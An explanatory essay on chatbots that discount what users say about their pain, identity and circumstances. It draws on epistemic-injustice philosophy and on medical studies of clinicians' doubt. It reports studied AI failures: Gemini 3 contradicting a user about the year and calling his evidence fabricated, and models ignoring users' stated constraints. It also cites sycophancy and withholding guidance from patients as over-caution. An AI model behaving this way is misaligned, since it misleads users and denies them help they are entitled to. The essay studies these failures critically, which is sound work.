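# When AI systems discount what users say about their own needs and situations

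## What it means for a model to discount a self-report

When people tell a chatbot that something hurts, what they want, how old they are, or what happened at work, they are giving a self-report. Chatbots run on large language models ("models" below), which developers train on huge amounts of text to produce replies. A model discounts a self-report when it gives the report less weight than the evidence warrants. It can do this openly, by telling the person that they are mistaken, or without expressing any doubt, in a reply that is friendly and accurate.

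In an invented example, a user writes: "I'm 58 and I work as a school librarian. My knees hurt too much for the stairs, and the lift is out until March. I think the school has to let me work on the ground floor. Please help me write to the head teacher." The model replies that knee pain can be very hard to live with, lists five strengthening exercises and recommends a physiotherapist. Every sentence of the reply might be true, but the model doesn't write the letter she asked for, and the broken lift, which is why she needs the letter now, has no effect on the reply.

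### Four kinds of self-report

In her message, the librarian reports on her inner states, beliefs, identity and circumstances. These four kinds of report differ in how well she can know whether they are true, and in whether anyone else could check them.

Her pain and her wish to work downstairs are inner states, and nobody is better placed than she is to report them. A doctor who finds worn cartilage or watches her climb a step has evidence about the pain but does not feel it. Her reports can still be wrong, because people exaggerate pain or play it down, and experiments on introspection suggest that people are often wrong about the causes of their own feelings and choices. So "my knees hurt" deserves more trust than "my knees hurt because the library is cold".

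A model has almost no grounds to doubt that she believes the school must accommodate her. Whether she is right is a separate question that depends on employment law, which the model may well be able to describe more accurately than she can. In a good reply, the model can tell her that the law differs from what she thinks and still take her belief into account. She may, for instance, have already told the head teacher that the school must accommodate her.

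Age, gender and profession are all matters of identity, but they differ in how well anyone else can check them. A birth certificate could settle a user's age and an employer could confirm their job, though a chatbot normally has access to neither. People also have reasons to misstate their age or profession when access to something depends on it. Gender identity is different, because no third party has better information than the speaker. *Moving Towards Epistemic Autonomy* (2025) describes the disbelief transgender people face about their own gender as a straightforward example of testimonial injustice, which is, roughly, giving speakers too little credibility because of prejudice about who they are.

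The broken lift is a circumstance. She has seen it, and a colleague could check it in a minute, but the model usually cannot. What a person has already tried ("I've done those exercises for a year") is also a circumstance, and such reports matter a lot because they rule out advice. Reports of circumstances can be wrong because people misremember or give only their own side. Someone describing a row with a sister may report her words fairly accurately but misjudge what she meant.

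The reports that outsiders find hardest to check, especially those about pain and wishes, are often the ones where the speaker knows the most compared with anyone else. So being impossible to verify is a poor reason, by itself, to discount a report.

### Six ways to discount a report

A model can discount a self-report by contradicting it, ignoring it, replacing it with an inference about the user, reinterpreting it as a symptom or a mood, demanding proof of it, or accepting it in words but not acting on it.

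Contradiction is the easiest form of discounting to notice. The model would tell the librarian that school lifts are never out of service for that long. In a real case, reported in The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told Google's model Gemini 3 that the year was 2025, and the model maintained that it was still 2024. Karpathy wrote that it "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it". When he supplied news articles and images, the model called them fabricated.

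The librarian's five exercises are a case of ignoring. Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, describe a similar case in which a person who has just lost a job is scared, has two months of savings and asks what to do first. A useful reply acknowledges the fear, then tells the person to file for unemployment today, work out their monthly spending and check their health insurance. Ariel and Laban worry about replies that tell the person to take time to process the loss and reach out to friends, but omit or bury the practical steps. They measure the difference with a "deletion test", in which raters mentally strike out every purely supportive sentence and judge whether what remains is still a complete reply.

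Ariel and Laban ran this test on 18 models. In scenarios that combined distress with a hard practical constraint, seven leading models together failed in 0.9% of replies, while three small models with downloadable weights failed in 33.3%. The leading models made the opposite mistake more often. When users wanted only to be heard ("I just need to vent"), these models pushed unrequested solutions in 8.2% of replies, and one of them, DeepSeek-V3, did so in 22.9%. Ariel and Laban wrote all the scenarios themselves, in English, and scored only the first reply, so rates in ordinary use may differ. But the two failures together show that a warmer tone would not solve the problem, because the user who had lost a job said they needed less comfort, while the venting user said they needed more.

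A model can also replace what a user has said about themselves with its own guess. If the librarian mentions that she loves video games, for example, the model might start to address her as a teenager. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) tested three small open models for this effect. Simulated users introduced themselves, for example as a man, and then spent six rounds asking about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits stereotypically associated with another group. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, to detect from each model's internal state which group the model assigned to the user. In up to 38.6% of conversations with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the probe detected a different gender from the one the user had stated at the start.

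Little of this appeared in the models' answers. When asked directly "What is my gender?", the models seldom named the stereotyped group. Only Google's Gemma 2 9B consistently shifted its advice and stories, where the stereotyped gender appeared in an additional 7.8% to 26.3% of answers. All three models date from 2024 and are small by current standards, so the experiment is better evidence that such overwriting can happen than of how often it happens now.

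Reinterpretation changes what the report is about, as when the librarian says that the stairs hurt and the model replies that she sounds anxious about work. Bye and Kuhlmann (2026), in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, call this "converting testimony into symptom". Their example is the response to users who objected when OpenAI retired its model GPT-4o in 2026. These users described what they were losing, and by Bye and Kuhlmann's account, commentators treated the descriptions as evidence of unhealthy dependency. Their position paper is about institutions, not model replies, and they accept that some users do come to serious harm. A user whom a model flatly contradicts can at least offer evidence, such as a photograph of the lift. Reinterpretation is harder to escape because, as Bye and Kuhlmann point out, the person's protest can count as another symptom.

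Demanding proof would mean asking the librarian for a doctor's letter before drafting anything. The clearest deployed example works on whole accounts, separately from the chat model's replies. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes software that estimates whether a ChatGPT user is under 18 from the account's age, hours of use, patterns of activity and the user's stated age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that the estimate can override a date of birth the user has already given, and that a misjudged adult can correct it with a live selfie or a government ID. A user who reports being under 18 at sign-up gets the teenage protections at once, with no proof. Treating the two claims differently is defensible, since teenagers have an obvious motive to claim to be older and hardly any adult has a motive to claim to be 15. Whether it amounts to discounting depends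 on how often the system is wrong about adults, and neither document gives an error rate.

Finally, a reply can accept a report and then ignore it: "I understand that stairs are out of the question for you. Try taking them one at a time, with a hand on the rail." *PersEvalBench* (2026), a test of whether AI graders can judge the use of personal information, deliberately includes this error. The researchers instruct a model to acknowledge the user's constraint in one sentence, recommend something that violates it, and justify the violation with a generic trade-off such as price or convenience. Because these replies are made to order, they aren't evidence of how common the error is. A search for expressions of doubt would miss the error, because the only sentence about the user's constraint accepts it.

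### Knowledge from training and knowledge from the conversation

Two facts about how models work help explain some of these failures. The first is that a model draws on two stores of information. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) distinguishes parametric knowledge, which is learned in training and stored in the model's internal numerical settings, from contextual knowledge, which comes from the text the model is currently working on. What the librarian says about herself is contextual knowledge. The model's parametric knowledge includes plenty about librarians, knees and lifts in general, but almost certainly nothing about her. When her case is unusual, her report conflicts with the general pattern.

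Gemini 3's trouble with the date was such a conflict. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* attributes it to training data that ended in 2024 and a lack of internet access; once connected, the model accepted the date and apologised. The same conflict can also affect how a model treats a user's own work. In the forum post *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a writer who had asked for help editing a nonfiction newsletter quotes the model's visible reasoning, which treated the newsletter as a "purely fictional scenario" because of its date. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* records similar reasoning in February 2026, but adds that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer. A model may therefore doubt a user's circumstances in its reasoning and still reply sensibly.

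How often models follow supplied text over their training varies a great deal. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two experiments in which researchers gave models text that contradicted their training. In one, from 2021, researchers only swapped a name in a passage, and models kept to the trained answer 47% of the time. In the other, from 2024, researchers supplied fluent passages supporting the contrary answer, and models followed the text 96% of the time. The paper attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence. Augenstein reports that, surprisingly, models were less likely to change their answers about facts that vary over time or with viewpoint than about facts that never change. She also reports that models reject supplied text less often when it comes from real documents than when researchers construct it.

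These experiments concern documents and general facts, so applying them to self-reports is an extrapolation. If the results do carry over, they are not encouraging, because a self-report is typically one sentence with nothing to back it up, and the facts of a person's life change often.

### Training on human ratings

Second, after training a model on text, developers collect judgements, often from people, about which of two replies is better, and adjust the model towards the preferred kind. A hired rater can tell whether a reply is polite and clear, but cannot know whether the librarian's lift is broken, and so cannot tell whether the reply gave her report the right weight.

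Users who rate their own conversations do know their situation, but their approval is also an imperfect guide. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which users gave higher ratings to some replies that made personal judgements for them. The paper also notes that models rarely ask a clarifying question where a person would, and tend to fill in the missing details themselves.

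Training on preferences can make a model more sycophantic, but it can also make it more responsive to what people need. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) treats it as well known that models trained on human feedback tend to conform to what users expect at the expense of accuracy, which is called sycophancy. Ariel and Laban found an improvement when they compared successive versions of one open model, OLMo-2, on the scenarios that mix distress with a practical constraint. The version trained only on text failed 52.3% of the time. Further training on example replies didn't change that rate, but training on pairs of better and worse replies cut it to 13.8%. This is one small model, scored mostly by AI graders, but the result is evidence that preference training doesn't have to make models soothing and useless. The outcome presumably depends on which replies the raters prefer.

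### Neither belief nor doubt

A model that believed every self-report would give adult settings to any 14-year-old who can type a false birth year. If it instead withheld belief until something confirmed what users say, it would leave the librarian without her letter, since it can confirm neither the pain nor the lift. This second rule would do the most damage to reports that only the speaker can make.

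The better standard is to give a self-report the weight that the evidence supports. That depends on how well placed the person is to know, whether they have a reason to misstate it, how likely the claim was before they made it, and whether anything else in the conversation bears on it. A model's weights are calibrated if they match how often the reports are true, so that about 80% of the reports it treats as 80% likely to be true are true. In some experiments, researchers know exactly how reliable a speaker is and can calculate the right weight. In ordinary conversation, the model has to use judgement, which can still be better or worse.

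By this standard, a model is not discounting a user's statement when it rightly gives that statement little weight. Examples are correcting a user who has the year wrong and asking the librarian a question because she said earlier that the lift was working again.

*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes trusting a speaker less from declining to assess them. A model that distrusts a speaker still uses what they said but gives it less weight, while a model that declines to assess them proceeds as if they had said nothing. Declining to assess speakers throws away information, and some people lose more by that than others. Arnold and colleagues see why it might still look like the safe option, since a model that judges no one cannot judge one group more harshly than another.

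What a model should do with a report also depends on how much harm a mistake would cause, not only on how likely the report is to be true. If the model writes the librarian's letter and she has exaggerated her pain, the head teacher receives a letter that was not strictly necessary. If it sends her exercises instead and she has not exaggerated, she climbs the stairs in pain until March. A user who says he is a pharmacist and asks what dose of a drug would be fatal may be just as likely to be telling the truth as she is. The model still has reason to hold back, without treating him as a liar, because someone could die if his report is false.

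## The philosophy of being disbelieved about oneself

A hearer who gives a self-report too little weight misjudges the evidence, and sometimes also wrongs the speaker. The philosopher Miranda Fricker gave an account of the difference in *Testimonial Injustice*, the opening chapter of *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), and most later writers either build on that account or attack it. Fricker was writing about people who listen to people, so whether the account also covers chatbots is a separate question.

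### Fricker's account

Hearers have to judge how far to trust a speaker, usually at once and with little to go on. To do this they rely on stereotypes, meaning widely held associations between a social group and some attribute. Fricker does not object to this in itself. Someone who trusts a stranger's advice about a rash because the stranger is a dermatologist is relying on a sound stereotype. The hearer's duty is to match the credibility they give the speaker to the evidence that the speaker is telling the truth.

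*Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi, 2026) expresses a credibility deficit as the amount by which the credibility a hearer assigns falls short of the speaker's reliability. If a woman's reports about her own pain are right nine times in ten and her doctor treats them as right six times in ten, the deficit is 0.3.

Not every credibility deficit is an injustice. In one of Fricker's examples, an ethicist looks up a man she is talking to, finds him listed under medical sciences and takes him for a medic, so she gives little weight to his views on moral philosophy. In fact he is an ethicist too, with a job in a medical department. She has only made an unlucky mistake. Fricker wouldn't call it an injustice even if the mistake came from a careless web search, because a stupid mistake about someone's job doesn't insult him.

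The deficit becomes an injustice when prejudice causes it, and in the central cases this is prejudice about the speaker's social identity. *Self-fulfilling testimonial injustice* (de Bruin, 2025) quotes a demanding definition of that prejudice. It must be a widely held, disparaging association between a group and some attribute, and it must resist counter-evidence because the person who holds it has an "ethically bad affective investment" in it. For example, someone who needs to think of a group as dishonest will not change their mind after meeting honest members of it.

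Fricker's main case comes from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, set in Alabama in 1935. Tom Robinson, a black man, stands trial for raping a young white woman, Mayella Ewell. His lawyer proves that whoever beat her led with the left fist, and Robinson's left arm has been disabled since a childhood accident. The prosecutor asks why he kept doing odd jobs for her without pay. Robinson answers truthfully that he felt sorry for her, and whatever trust the all-white jury had in him collapses. In that town, a black man who pities a white woman is claiming to be better off than she is, which the racist code forbids. The jurors hold an honest report of his feelings against him, though nobody knew more about those feelings than he did, and they convict him.

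Fricker insists that the jurors sincerely believe the defendant is guilty. De Bruin finds it equally reasonable to read them as knowing he is innocent and using the stereotype to get the verdict they want. The verdict would be the same either way. When we can see only what a hearer does, as is often the case with a chatbot, we have the same difficulty telling disbelief from indifference to the truth.

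The jury has not only convicted an innocent man but also wronged Robinson as a knower, someone able to pass knowledge on to others. Fricker compares a speaker in this position to a felled tree whose age people can tell from its rings. They may still extract information from him, but they do not take his word. The injustice is also systematic, because he faces the same prejudice at work, in law and in the rest of his life. Researchers also suffer testimonial injustice when a journal's referees dismiss their papers out of dislike for a research method, but it need not affect them anywhere else.

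Critics have questioned whether the wrong has much to do with knowledge. Robinson still knows what happened at the Ewells' house, no matter how few people believe him, and *Is testimonial injustice epistemic?* sets out the objection that a speaker who is disbelieved need not lose any knowledge or confidence. In *Prejudice, Harming Knowers, and Testimonial Injustice*, Perrine considers five cases in which prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker too little credibility. In the mildest, the hearer still believes the speaker, only less readily, and Perrine finds it implausible that this harms the speaker as a knower. Perrine finds such harm much more plausible in the worst case, where the speaker recognises the prejudice and begins to doubt their own competence.

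Showing that a model gives a user's word too little weight does not seem to be enough to show that it harmed the user. If a model gives slightly too little weight to a school librarian's report of knee pain but still writes her letter to the head teacher, she has lost nothing.

### Missing words and silent speakers

A victim of testimonial injustice can at least say what happened, whereas in hermeneutical injustice a gap in shared concepts leaves someone unable to make sense of an experience or to get others to understand it. Fricker's best-known example is Carmita Wood, who left her job in a nuclear physics department at Cornell University in the 1970s after a professor subjected her to what people now call sexual harassment. The term was not yet in use. When she applied for unemployment insurance, she gave "personal reasons" for leaving, and the office turned her down. The gap was unjust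 because people like Wood had had too little part in shaping the shared concepts.

Often people have their own understanding of their experience, but others refuse to use it. *First-person disavowals of digital phenotyping and epistemic injustice in psychiatry* (Slack and Barclay, 2023) recounts the case of Holly, who told her psychiatrist that she heard voices. The psychiatrist sent her for tests of her brain's electrical activity and told her she was hallucinating. Holly felt that the psychiatrist had not listened, because the experience was positive and meaningful to her. The diagnosis may have been correct, but it did not take into account what she was trying to say.

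A language model learns from written text, so it is likely to do worst with experiences that few people have written about. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) extends this point to whole languages, arguing that hermeneutical injustice occurs when the training data for a language lack the words or concepts a community needs to express itself. The paper also counts systematic mistranslation as testimonial injustice. That stretches Fricker's term, since a model may mistranslate a language only because its developers had little text to train it on.

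Disbelief also changes what people say. Kristie Dotson (2011), in *Tracking Epistemic Violence, Tracking Practices of Silencing*, describes how hearers silence members of oppressed groups through harmful ignorance. In testimonial quieting, the audience fails to recognise the speaker as someone who could know. In testimonial smothering, speakers shorten or withhold what they would have said because they expect the audience to take it badly. *Testimonial smothering and domestic violence disclosure in clinical contexts* argues that ill people with a history of domestic abuse are vulnerable to smothering when they see clinicians, who might have been able to help. Joly Chock and Matheson, in *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism*, argue that people who smother their testimony are also being paternalistic, since they decide for the audience, without asking, what it should hear.

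Quieting resembles what Arnold and colleagues call declining to assess, where a model continues as though the speaker had said nothing. Smothering is harder to study because conversation logs contain only what users chose to share. Quaresmini and colleagues define the deficit in smothering as the difference between what a speaker could safely share and what they do share. For example, a user who has found that any mention of despair brings up a helpline number may ask about insomnia instead, and the transcript will show a sensible question with a sensible answer.

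Disbelief can also be self-fulfilling. Fricker's second main example is Marge Sherwood, from the film *The Talented Mr Ripley*, who rightly suspects Tom Ripley of murdering her fiancé, Dickie Greenleaf. Dickie's father dismisses her suspicion by telling her that there is female intuition and then there are facts. As de Bruin recounts, steady disbelief makes Marge frantic and half-coherent, which then seems to confirm that people were right not to trust her. A chatbot user who has to repeat the same complaint four times, and is typing in capitals by the fourth, could seem unreliable in the same way.

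### First-person authority and its limits

Marge's suspicion was about someone else. When people talk about themselves, a hearer who disagrees contradicts them on a subject they normally know best. Philosophers use the term "first-person authority" for the special standing people have when they speak about themselves.

*You Think You Know Someone* (Henckel, 2025) examines what happens when others refuse to believe what a person says about herself. Viola, a trans woman, tells her twin brother Sebastian that she is a woman, and he replies that she isn't. In *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, by contrast, Dickie's father distrusts Marge because she is a woman, but he never doubts that she is one. Sebastian's prejudice is about what Viola is telling him, so he treats her saying it as a reason to distrust her.

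Prejudice can also attach to the subject of a report, regardless of the speaker's identity. Henckel takes from the philosopher Davis the case of a respected male doctor whose colleagues dismiss him when he raises fibromyalgia, a chronic pain condition that they associate with women. A chatbot often has no information about who the user is, including their sex or race, but it could still give some kinds of complaint less weight than they deserve.

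Philosophers disagree about where first-person authority comes from. Talia Bettcher, whose work on trans identity Henckel builds on, holds that it is purely ethical. Bettcher thinks that denial, self-deception and wishful thinking are too common for people to count as experts on their own attitudes, but that others should still treat what people say about themselves as authoritative, for reasons of autonomy.

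Henckel argues that people can be experts on themselves even though they are fallible. Some people know their gender as directly as they know that they are in pain. Many trans people work it out slowly, from their feelings, their bodies, the way others treat them and comparisons with other people's lives. They end up with more evidence than almost anyone they will meet, and they have spent longer thinking about it. A hearer who wants true beliefs therefore has reason to defer to them, apart from any duty of respect. The speaker might still be wrong, but to be in a position to correct them, a hearer would need at least as much relevant evidence and a grasp of the concepts involved, and would have to weigh that evidence without letting prejudice decide the matter.

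A chatbot will almost never have that much evidence. It typically has a few paragraphs from someone who has a lifetime to draw on.

The argument is persuasive about gender, but it doesn't extend to everything people say about themselves. Henckel borrows the idea of hard-won self-knowledge from the philosopher Quassim Cassam, whose examples include knowing whether one is a racist, and whether one is really in love or only infatuated. People fool themselves about such things. They have the most evidence, but they may also have a motive to misread it, so a friend who has watched them for years may judge better.

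A model is seldom in the friend's position on such questions, or on people's motives. If a user says that he shouts at his children because he is tired, there may well be more to it, and a model could reasonably ask, but it has no basis for telling him the real reason.

Philosophers also disagree about whether hearers owe people belief or only suitable treatment. Turyn, another philosopher Henckel discusses, argues for belief, while Bettcher's norm concerns how people act. Bettcher's norm is easier to apply to a chatbot, because one can check how a model treats a user's statement without first deciding whether the model believes anything.

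### When a machine infers one thing and the person says another

Developers of digital phenotyping continuously collect data such as movement, calls and heart rate from people's phones and wearable devices, and use software to infer whether someone has a mental illness or is about to relapse. Slack and Barclay ask what happens when the software infers this and the person denies it.

The software has to infer a cause from the data. If someone has stopped charging their phone, they may be depressed, since depression can make people neglect such things. But the phone might be switched off, or its owner might be lazy. A phone left on a table for hours can suggest that its owner is asleep, and someone with a broken leg will move around less and see fewer people, as a depressed person might. Normally one could clear this up by asking the person.

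Slack and Barclay argue that asking patients may not be enough in psychiatry. Clinicians often give psychiatric patients little credibility to begin with, and may take a patient's denial of illness as a symptom of the illness. Clinicians are also likely to overrate the software's result, because data from a device seem objective next to a patient's word. And since neither patient nor clinician can usually see how the software reached its result, the patient has nothing specific to rebut. Slack and Barclay retell the story of a young man on a psychiatric ward in Munich who said he was related to the Soviet leader. His psychiatrist dismissed this as a delusion, but it was true.

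Some arithmetic strengthens the case. Slack and Barclay cite a study in which Henson and colleagues used smartphones to monitor 63 people with schizophrenia, and 27 people for comparison, for three to six months. The method flagged 89% of relapses (its sensitivity) and correctly left 75% of other cases unflagged (its specificity). Suppose, for illustration, that 100 out of 1,000 monitored patients are about to relapse. The software would flag 89 of them, but also 225 of the 900 who are stable. Only 28% of the 314 flagged patients would be about to relapse.

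Suppose that 60% of the relapsing patients and 95% of the stable ones deny that anything is wrong. Then about 53 relapsing patients and 214 stable patients reject the result, and a patient who rejects it has a 20% chance of being in relapse, down from 28% before the denial. Denial would be evidence of illness only if ill people denied being ill more often than well people did, which is unlikely because nearly everyone who is well will say so.

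One in five of these patients is still wrong, and a missed relapse can be dangerous. Slack and Barclay expect the software to be right in some disputes, and they point out that its data could also support a patient, such as one who says a drug isn't working. They conclude that a result should "at most trigger a conversation", and that nobody should use it alone to justify detention or forced treatment. Clinically validated tools were still rare when they wrote, so their argument is mostly a warning about how clinicians might use them.

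Slack and Barclay cite research on software already used to monitor prescriptions for controlled drugs, in which clinicians gave the software's information more weight than what patients told them. Pozzi (2023), in *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*, argues more generally that systems which mediate between patient and physician can lower a patient's credibility without valid justification.

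A chatbot that infers a user's mood from a few messages has much less evidence than a phone full of sensors. If it says a user sounds depressed and the user says they aren't, the same reasoning applies, and their answer should normally count against the inference.

### Can a machine commit testimonial injustice?

On a strict reading of Fricker, a language model can't commit testimonial injustice. That requires a prejudiced hearer, and prejudice requires a bad emotional investment, which nobody has shown a language model to have. If a model answers women and men differently, it may be making the same kind of error as the ethicist, misled by its training text as the ethicist was by a web page. De Bruin separates hearers who disbelieve because it serves them from those who rely on a mental shortcut. A model's errors look more like mental shortcuts, but de Bruin treats self-serving disbelief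 as the archetype of testimonial injustice, partly because it is easier to tell apart from a mere mistake.

Some philosophers have a broader idea of prejudice. Dickie's father may mean well towards Marge and may not notice that he is using her sex to silence her, but Fricker still counts this as an exercise of power over her. Henckel concludes that identity prejudice need not be an attitude at all. Fricker also allows that shared ideas about social groups can control people without any individual using them to do so. A model trained on a society's writing will have absorbed many of those ideas, and its developers' choices about data and design may add others.

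This move makes the concept meaningless if taken too far. *Equity Bias* (Lockwood, 2026) states that AI systems commit both testimonial and hermeneutical injustice, but it uses the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer's notion of prejudice, which covers any prior assumption that shapes understanding. Every hearer, including a fair one, has prejudices in that sense, so they can't distinguish injustice from error.

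Perrine drops the requirement of prejudice and holds that people suffer testimonial injustice when something interferes in important ways with their capacity to give knowledge, whatever the cause. This definition applies easily to chatbots. If the librarian reports that the lift is broken and the reply doesn't take this into account, she has failed to convey what she knows, and it hardly matters to her whether the cause was contempt or a statistical association. The drawback is that the definition will probably count some innocent mistakes as injustices too.

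According to the University of Oregon's *UO data ethicist cautions against overreliance on algorithms*, Ramón Alvarado argues that epistemic injustice can occur even when an algorithm does better than a human, citing the fact that nobody can see how it got its answer. Opacity is a fair complaint, but it is different from testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense, which requires a credibility deficit. There is no such deficit if a model gives a report exactly the weight that the evidence supports.

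The better reason to use the theory is that a model's errors can follow a pattern. If a model gives too little weight to what speakers of one dialect report, on medical, legal and workplace questions alike, those speakers face something close to what Fricker calls systematic testimonial injustice. A single model may also be answering millions of people. Fricker defines prejudice partly by its resistance to counter-evidence, and researchers can test a model for this by supplying proof and checking whether the reply changes. But a pattern by group does not by itself prove that the model has inherited a prejudice, because even training meant to make a model fair can produce credibility deficits.

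Recent work on generative AI often compares what models do to testimonial injustice without claiming that models commit it. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) discusses an audit in which Wilson and Caliskan used three models to match résumés to job descriptions, changing only the names. The models favoured White-associated names in 85.1% of the racial comparisons. Karnatak and colleagues call this "structurally analogous" to testimonial injustice, but say they attribute neither prejudice nor agency to the models. They also note that the audit can't show whether the result came from learned social associations, the frequency of the names or something else.

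Karnatak and colleagues' other example is closer to self-report. In IatroBench, a medical test by Gringras (2026), models gave more complete guidance when the question seemed to come from a physician than when a patient asked about the same clinical facts. In the motivating example, a psychiatrist got detailed advice on safely reducing a dose, while a patient with the same problem got a generic referral. Karnatak and colleagues see this as a failure to treat the patient's need for guidance as legitimate.

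That is only partly convincing. Someone's profession affects what they can safely do with advice about doses, whereas a name has no bearing on whether a person can do a job. Karnatak and colleagues accept that models may treat professionals differently if the difference is explicit and justified. But the scenarios described people who had no access to ordinary care or whom it had already failed. Referring them back to that care ignores what they have said about their circumstances, whether or not models should trust physicians more.

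Quaresmini and colleagues measure deficits and leave open what makes them wrongful. Experimenters can likewise establish how large a model's deficit is and which users it affects without deciding whether a machine can be unjust. The company that develops the model, however, can be to blame in ways that the model perhaps cannot. If it does not know that its model discounts what one group of users reports, it may have made an innocent error, but it loses that excuse if researchers show it the figures and it releases the model unchanged.

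## Patients who are not believed: medical records, experiments and interviews

Doctors rely on what patients tell them and write much of it down, and hospitals record the treatment that follows. Researchers can therefore study disbelief more closely in medicine than almost anywhere else, and medicine has the largest body of evidence on it. This evidence is mostly counts of words and prescriptions in medical records, experiments with fictional patients, and patient interviews.

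### Carel and Kidd's claim

*Epistemic injustice in healthcare* (Carel and Kidd, 2014) begins with a scene Carel watched in an English hospital. A doctor is stitching a woman who has just given birth. She says it really hurts, and nobody responds. When she asks whether the doctor is using anaesthetic, he calmly answers that there is no need because he has nearly finished. She is too exhausted to ask again.

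Carel and Kidd think health professionals often presume that ill people are confused, over-emotional or unstable because they are ill, without considering whether this is true of the particular patient. That presumption would be the prejudice that Fricker's account of testimonial injustice requires. It can lead professionals to ignore what a patient says, to listen kindly without considering that it might be useful, or to accept it as information but give the patient no part in interpreting it. Carel and Kidd don't think that doctors usually do this on purpose, or that medicine has to work this way.

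Lack of time may partly explain why patients are not believed. Kidd and Carel (2016), in *Epistemic Injustice and Illness*, blame short consultations and standard protocols as well as stereotypes such as "the moaner". They cite a 1984 study of 74 office visits in which doctors first interrupted after 18 seconds on average, and only 17 patients finished their opening statement.

Another possible cause is the way doctors rank evidence. *Epistemic injustice in psychiatry* (Crichton, Carel and Kidd, 2017) argues that medical training teaches doctors to trust test results over what patients report, and that psychiatrists keep the habit although they have almost no such tests. Crichton and colleagues also describe how many psychiatric patients learn to hide psychotic symptoms, because admitting to them can lead to detention and forced medication. If a patient admits to them anyway, a psychiatrist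 may conclude that the illness is too severe for the patient to conceal.

These are arguments from cases and clinical experience. To find out whether doctors doubt some patients more than others, researchers turned to medical notes.

### Doubt in medical notes

A doctor who writes "she has a headache" states the headache as fact. Writing "she reports a headache" leaves open whether she has one, and "she claims to have a headache" suggests that she may not. Words like "claims" and "insists" are doubt markers, which signal the writer's disbelief in another person's account.

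In a study published in 2021, Mary Catherine Beach and other researchers counted words that signal doubt, as well as quotation marks, in 9,251 notes that 165 physicians at one American internal medicine clinic had written about 3,374 patients. The odds that a note contained words signaling doubt were 1.25 times as high for Black patients as for White patients, and the odds that it contained quotation marks were 1.48 times as high. The odds of quotation marks were also 1.22 times as high in notes about women as in notes about men, but notes about women were no more likely to contain words signaling doubt.

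Quotation marks in medical records are ambiguous. Medical schools encourage students to quote patients so that the record keeps the patient's own voice. But if a doctor writes that a patient had a "reaction" to a drug, the next reader may well conclude that she didn't have one.

The figures above adjust for differences between physicians. Without that adjustment, the gap was wider, and the odds of a doubt marker were 1.56 times as high for Black patients as for White patients. Some physicians used this language more than others, whatever the patient's race, and Black patients were more likely to see those physicians. Part of the gap therefore came from which physicians patients saw, not from individual physicians treating their Black and White patients differently, but Black patients' records still expressed more doubt.

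*Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility* (Beach, Harrigian and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger analysis, covering 13,065,081 notes about some 1.5 million patients in one health system. It did not count quotation marks or neutral verbs like "reports", and it used software trained to consider context. The software was trained to count "he insists he has stopped drinking" but not "he insists on being seen by a cardiologist", which makes the patient sound demanding, not dishonest.

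Explicit doubt was rare, appearing in 0.82% of notes. The odds were 1.29 times as high for Black patients as for White patients, after adjustment for age, insurance, department, addiction, severe mental illness and several other factors. Because such language is rare, this means that notes about Black patients were almost 29% more likely to contain it. The gap was wider for language doubting patients' competence (odds ratio 1.50) than for language doubting their honesty (1.16). The competence category included "poor historian", medical slang for a patient who gives a poor account of their own illness. Notes about Black patients were also less likely to call the patient a good historian.

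The results didn't show a general bias against minorities. Notes about Asian patients contained less doubt than notes about White patients, and notes about Hispanic patients did not differ overall. "Drug-seeking" and similar terms were less common in notes about Black patients, and Beach and colleagues suspect that clinicians avoid them because they know the stereotype. If so, doctors who are aware of a problem can change their wording, but they may still hold the same beliefs.

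Lee, Aysola and colleagues (2024), in *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt*, found a racial gap in another health system, but they defined doubt so broadly that 71% of 54,936 admission notes contained it. Their list of doubt words included "reports" and "denies", which each appeared in about 42% of notes. The odds that a note contained a listed word were 1.21 times as high for Black patients as for White patients. If 70% of notes about White patients contained such a word, about 74% of notes about Black patients would.

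The broad definition is hard to defend as a measure of disbelief. Lee and colleagues suggest replacing "She reports taking all her medications" with "She took all her medications", but the second version states as fact something the doctor has only heard, and a colleague reading it can't tell that nobody checked. The narrow definition, however, probably misses a good deal. Beach and colleagues give the example of a note that a patient "reports adherence to meds but doesn't know Lasix dosing", which casts doubt without using any word on their list.

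Counting words in medical notes gives some indication of how far a doctor trusted a patient, but it can't show whether the patient was telling the truth. To conclude that the extra doubt is unwarranted, one has to assume that Black and White patients in similar circumstances describe their own health equally reliably. That assumption seems fair, but the notes can't confirm it.

### One patient, two notes

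Experimenters can avoid this problem by using a fictional patient. Beach and colleagues cite a randomised experiment from 2018 in which 413 medical students and junior doctors each read one of two notes. Both notes gave the same medical facts about a 28-year-old man who had come to an emergency department with severe pain from sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that in the United States mostly affects Black people.

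In the neutral note, the patient "still has 10/10 pain". In the other, he insists that his pain is "still a 10", his medicine is a "narcotic" instead of an "opioid", and he refuses his oxygen mask rather than not tolerating it. That note also mentions that he had been hanging out with friends outside McDonald's. The researchers took this language from real records.

Those who read the second note, which contained loaded phrases, liked the patient less. Their attitude scores averaged 20.3 on a scale from 7 to 35, compared with 25.1 among readers of the neutral note. The junior doctors also chose how to treat his pain, and those who had read the second note chose less aggressive treatment (4.7 against 5.3, on a scale from 2 to 7). Many readers could point out the loaded phrases when the researchers asked about them after the decisions had been made.

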